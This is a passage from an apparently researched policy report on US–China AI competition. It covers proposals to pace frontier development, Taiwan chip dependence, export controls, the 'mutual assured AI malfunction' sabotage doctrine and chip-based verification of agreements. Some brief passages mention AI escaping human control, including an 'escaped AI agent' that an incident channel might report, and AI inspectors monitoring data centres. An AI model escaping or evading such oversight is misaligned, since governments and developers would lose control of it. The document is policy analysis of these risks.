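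Parrack thinks a steadier pace might not slow the United States down, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A slower pace would also leave time to protect models from theft. Without that protection, he says, the lead is "functionally illusory".

His argument would be much weaker if China pooled its chips and American companies did not. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading American developer has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as a single Chinese national project. If research speed rises with compute as it does in Parrack's example, the American developer would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. It could then slow down only enough to make a year's progress take 15 to 17 months without losing any of its lead.

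The plan also requires American developers to slow down together. If only one slowed down, its American rivals would overtake it long before any Chinese company could.

### Replies to the proposal

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses that make small custom models can't. This is a reasonable objection to rules for every model, but Amodei's would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which already spend billions of dollars. The rules could still favour today's leaders over newcomers to the frontier.

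Anthropic's version of the waiting period might have the opposite effect, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the law worked the same way, a company that matched the best existing model would not have to wait, so the leader would lose ground to its American rivals.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's appeal was poorly received outside Anthropic. But OpenAI's leaders called for limits on the same day. They want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people and to raise that limit only as safeguards improve. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that they did not say what role the government would have or who would enforce the limits. Such an agreement would be hard to keep among companies whose AI development is only a few months apart.

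Other critics think the proposal is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to barely slowing down while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland supports most of the proposal but thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. He too would rely on an American lead, but only if no deal is possible, in which case he would have American developers continue as slowly as they can without losing.

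Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how a government should slow AI. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei mentioned such a cap in September but now prefers to block models that become more capable without becoming safer, because this rewards companies for improving safety. A compute cap is easier to check, and it would directly use America's surplus of chips to gain time.

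### Whether the race is partly a story

Some critics doubt that the United States and China are in the kind of race these plans assume. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of the pressure to a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins everything. Chan's view that Chinese officials care more about using AI throughout the economy supports this doubt.

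*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the country that builds it first will control it.

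*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running a strategy game in which players act as governments and companies. Players usually portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, contrary to the common assumption that a Chinese winner would be less careful. This reflects the players' beliefs and doesn't show how the Chinese government would behave, but it is a reason not to equate an American lead with a safe outcome.

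The competition is real. Chinese developers keep releasing models only a few months behind the best American ones. It is doubtful, though, that the first to reach some level of AI will win for good. But developers act on what they believe about their rivals, so a mistaken belief can be as dangerous as a true one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that wrongly thinks its rival is close cuts safety as much as it would if the rival were close.

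## Chip dependence, conflict and the chance of agreement

A war over Taiwan would stop nearly all deliveries of new AI chips to American developers, but it would probably hurt China's economy more than America's. Each country can also withhold supplies that the other needs. Because so few factories make AI chips, counting the chips could help governments check compliance with an agreement to limit AI. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to limit AI development.

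### What each country would lose

Virtually all leading AI chips come from Taiwan. OpenAI, for example, chose Taiwan's TSMC to make Jalapeño, the first chip it helped design. To stop depending on Taiwan, a country would have to replace much more than TSMC's factories. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone relies on 150 Taiwanese partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

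President Trump expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by 2029. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But the Council on Foreign Relations says shortages of labour and water limit how fast chipmakers can expand. If Taiwan's factories stopped in 2027, most of the lost supply would probably take years to replace. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends approving second suppliers in advance and stockpiling minerals.

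Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Even a peaceful Chinese takeover of Taiwan would leave the United States with few good responses, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, because there are too few chip factories elsewhere.

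In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a wider economic separation. These tables capture indirect dependence. A carmaker may buy few chips itself but need many through the companies that make its brakes and displays. The standard calculation adds up the purchases at every stage:

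total inputs per dollar of output = A + A² + A³ + …

A is the table of what each industry buys directly, A² adds what its suppliers buy, and so on. China probably fares worse because its factories put chips into many of the world's phones, computers and appliances.

Such tables usually assume that companies can't switch suppliers or redesign their products, so they describe the first months of a crisis better than its fifth year. Epoch AI's figure also covers whole economies. In AI alone, the United States is probably more exposed than China, because US developers get nearly all their chips from TSMC, while Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC.

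### Whether dependence deters an attack

Many people think China is less likely to attack Taiwan because its own economy needs the island's chips, an idea known as the "silicon shield". In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) suggest that a Dutch lithography machine may do more to deter a war than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons.

Lawfare points out that export controls could weaken this protection. A country that already can't buy the best chips has less to lose if the factories stop. China may be preparing to do without those factories. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

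The controls cover only a small part of what China buys. Chinese factories can still get Taiwanese chips for most ordinary products, which helps explain why China remained so exposed after four years of controls. The shield has probably weakened much more for China's AI industry than for its economy. A better reason to doubt the shield is that Xi Jinping's wish to unify with Taiwan does not depend on chips, so the expected damage might persuade him to wait but not to give up that goal.

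Taiwan's safety also depends on whether the United States would defend it. The Stimson Center argues that joint investment in AI chips ties American interests more closely to the island. Over time, the new factories in Arizona could weaken that tie by making Taiwan easier to replace.

A Chinese government that feared losing the AI race permanently might see an advantage in stopping Taiwan's factories, because American developers would lose more new chips than Chinese developers would. But the Americans would keep the chips they already had. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share, the United States had roughly 12 million H100e at the end of 2025 and China had 1.7 million. At Huawei's 2026 rate of about 0.9 million a year, China would need 12 years to close that gap. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would still need almost four, and the American stock has grown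 a great deal since 2025. China would therefore sacrifice a great deal by stopping Taiwan's production and still need years to catch up.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A government that feared falling too far behind could attack its rival's AI projects directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments will do this if a rival gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. The rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other governments therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

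*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and says it already exists. A government would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last step, bomb the data centre. In this account, the threat of sabotage would deter any government from trying to build superintelligence alone.

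The argument depends on a comparison that each government would have to make. It gains from sabotage if:

s × H > K

H is the harm a government expects from its rival's project, s is the chance that sabotage prevents that harm, and K is the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Critics doubt that governments can estimate H, that s is high enough, and that anyone would believe a threat to act when K could include a war.

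To estimate H, a government needs to know how far its rival has got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether the people inside have discovered a much better training method. There may also be no clear moment to act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the use of AI to build better AI as a spectrum rather than a threshold, and developers are already some way along it.

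Destroying one data center would also not be enough to disable a country's AI. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, less than a tenth of the compute in the United States. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, losing a tenth of it would set the country back about two weeks. An attack would do far more damage if it destroyed a training run or the only copy of a model, but developers can keep backups elsewhere.

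Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hiding or protecting a project is harder still. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers instead protected their systems well against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

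Secret sabotage may also fail to deter a government because training runs often break down for ordinary reasons, and the government may not realise that anyone attacked it. This uncertainty makes sabotage safer for the attacker, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear in advance what they would do at each stage and to build data centres far from cities.

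If they are right, a larger American lead in chips could make an attack more likely, because it gives China more to fear. This differs from the race models, in which a large lead makes the leader more careful. But the present lead is only several months, and China can still hope to close it by ordinary means. A government would have much more reason to risk an attack if it believed its rival was about to gain a permanent lead.

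### What each country can withhold

The United States and its allies can withhold advanced chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power. China's strength is in materials and simpler parts. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, although only a little over 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China. Losing a small share of its supplies can still stop a factory, because it can't make up for one missing material with more of another.

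China also makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that losing this supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several industries.

China has already used some of this leverage. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned sales of both to American buyers. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, and that October it announced much wider restrictions. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the wider restrictions and the ban on the two metals for about a year.

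In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but doesn't cover foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so it would do little to stop foreigners from using today's open-weight models. The controls could matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work.

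Each side weakens its own threat by using it, because American controls encourage China to make its own chips and Chinese restrictions encourage other countries to open mines and refineries. These substitutes take years to develop, so both governments can still do a lot of damage in the short term. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from fully committing to strict controls. But the American government still issued its November rule on overseas data centres days before Trump left to meet Xi.

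### Using chips to check an agreement

Governments could use the same concentrated supply chain to limit AI together. Nobody can count ideas, but inspectors can count chips, and large numbers of them need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. They have in mind mainly keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but an agreement between the United States and China would need much the same checks:

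| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Records of production, sales and scrapped chips | Some chips are already missing, and a country might have secret factories |
| Where the chips are | Timed signals, sealed cameras and visits | Someone could tamper with a chip or never connect it |
| What the chips are doing | Limits built into the chips, and examination of code on site | A developer could divide training among small sites |

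A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip answers with a secret key that only it holds. The time this takes sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A computer at a known location can work out the greatest distance a chip could be from it by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. If the reply takes two thousandths of a second, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Several such computers can therefore show which country a chip is in, unless someone has extracted the chip's key and copied it elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues say manufacturers could add this function to existing chips through a software update. However, the owner of a smuggled chip would have good reason not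 to install the update.

A chip's location does not show what the chip is being used for. Chips could be built so that they cannot join a large cluster without permission, or so that they stop working unless their owner regularly renews a digital licence. Both methods would let someone switch off another country's computers, which a government may fear more than cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could inspect code inside a data centre and report only whether it broke the rules. This would protect company secrets, but they call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector.

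Smuggled chips are a serious problem for a strict limit on training compute. An agreement might, for example, ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks xAI used for Grok 4. About 4,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could reach that limit in a year, using around eight megawatts. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China is 165 times the capacity of those 4,000 chips, and outsiders don't know where most of it is. Trade records can show that chips are missing, but not where they went.

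A looser limit would be easier to check. A run of 10²⁸ operations would take 400,000 H100s a year to complete and draw about 800 megawatts, so anyone breaking the limit would need most of the smuggled chips in one place or well connected to each other. But this limit would become less useful as methods improved. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until violations became easy to hide again.

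TSMC's records would not include the chips SMIC makes for Huawei, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip and memory factories. China would surely ask for similar access in the United States and Taiwan. This gap in the records is manageable for now because Huawei's output is small, but it will matter more if China becomes self-sufficient in chips.

### Whether export controls help or harm an agreement

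Controls give the United States something to offer. Rhodium Group compares strict enforcement with a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. It estimates how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies could use:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chipmaking successfully | 2030, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
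| Renting through American companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 5 | 17 |

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, choosing the deal over strict controls would shorten the United States' lead by two or three months in 2027 and by two to six months in 2030. That could be worth accepting in exchange for limits on the most dangerous AI development. Rented chips are also much easier to check than smuggled ones, because American companies could see how much compute their Chinese customers used, and they could cut off any customer that broke an agreement.

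What China would give in return is less clear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had wanted far more, but their government held back imports. If Chinese leaders value self-reliance more than H200s, the United States would have to offer better chips or chipmaking machines, which are much harder to take back.

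Controls can also make an agreement less attractive to China. If both countries stopped adding chips, the United States would keep its sevenfold advantage. If progress then came only from better methods, at three- to tenfold a year, that advantage would amount to a lead of 10 to 21 months, longer than today's, so China would have little reason to accept. An equal limit on each country's largest training run would seem fairer to China, but the United States would have to give up most of its chip advantage.

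Distrust makes an agreement harder, because Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a system for tracking chips was another way to keep their country behind. The controls also push Chinese developers towards smuggled and domestic chips, which are the hardest to count. But better enforcement would leave fewer chips unaccounted for, and an agreement would need that too. Controls are most likely to help if the United States is willing to relax them in exchange for inspection, because China gains nothing by cooperating if the controls will stay whatever it does.

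### Where the talks stand

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported in July that former American officials argued the talks would also give Washington useful insight into Chinese AI. The first meeting took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Those negotiations also covered an extension of the previous year's trade truce.

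During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as covering both risks and benefits, with another round in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

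Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. A warning could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but only if the other country noticed the escape and chose to report it.

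Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. Counting chips would not help check this promise, because it concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how much compute they have. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

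Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Bessent insists that competition over AI will not affect the military agreement, and the November chip rule did not stop the two leaders from reaching it. But they have not announced any limit on training or any inspection of data centres, which would require much more trust. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
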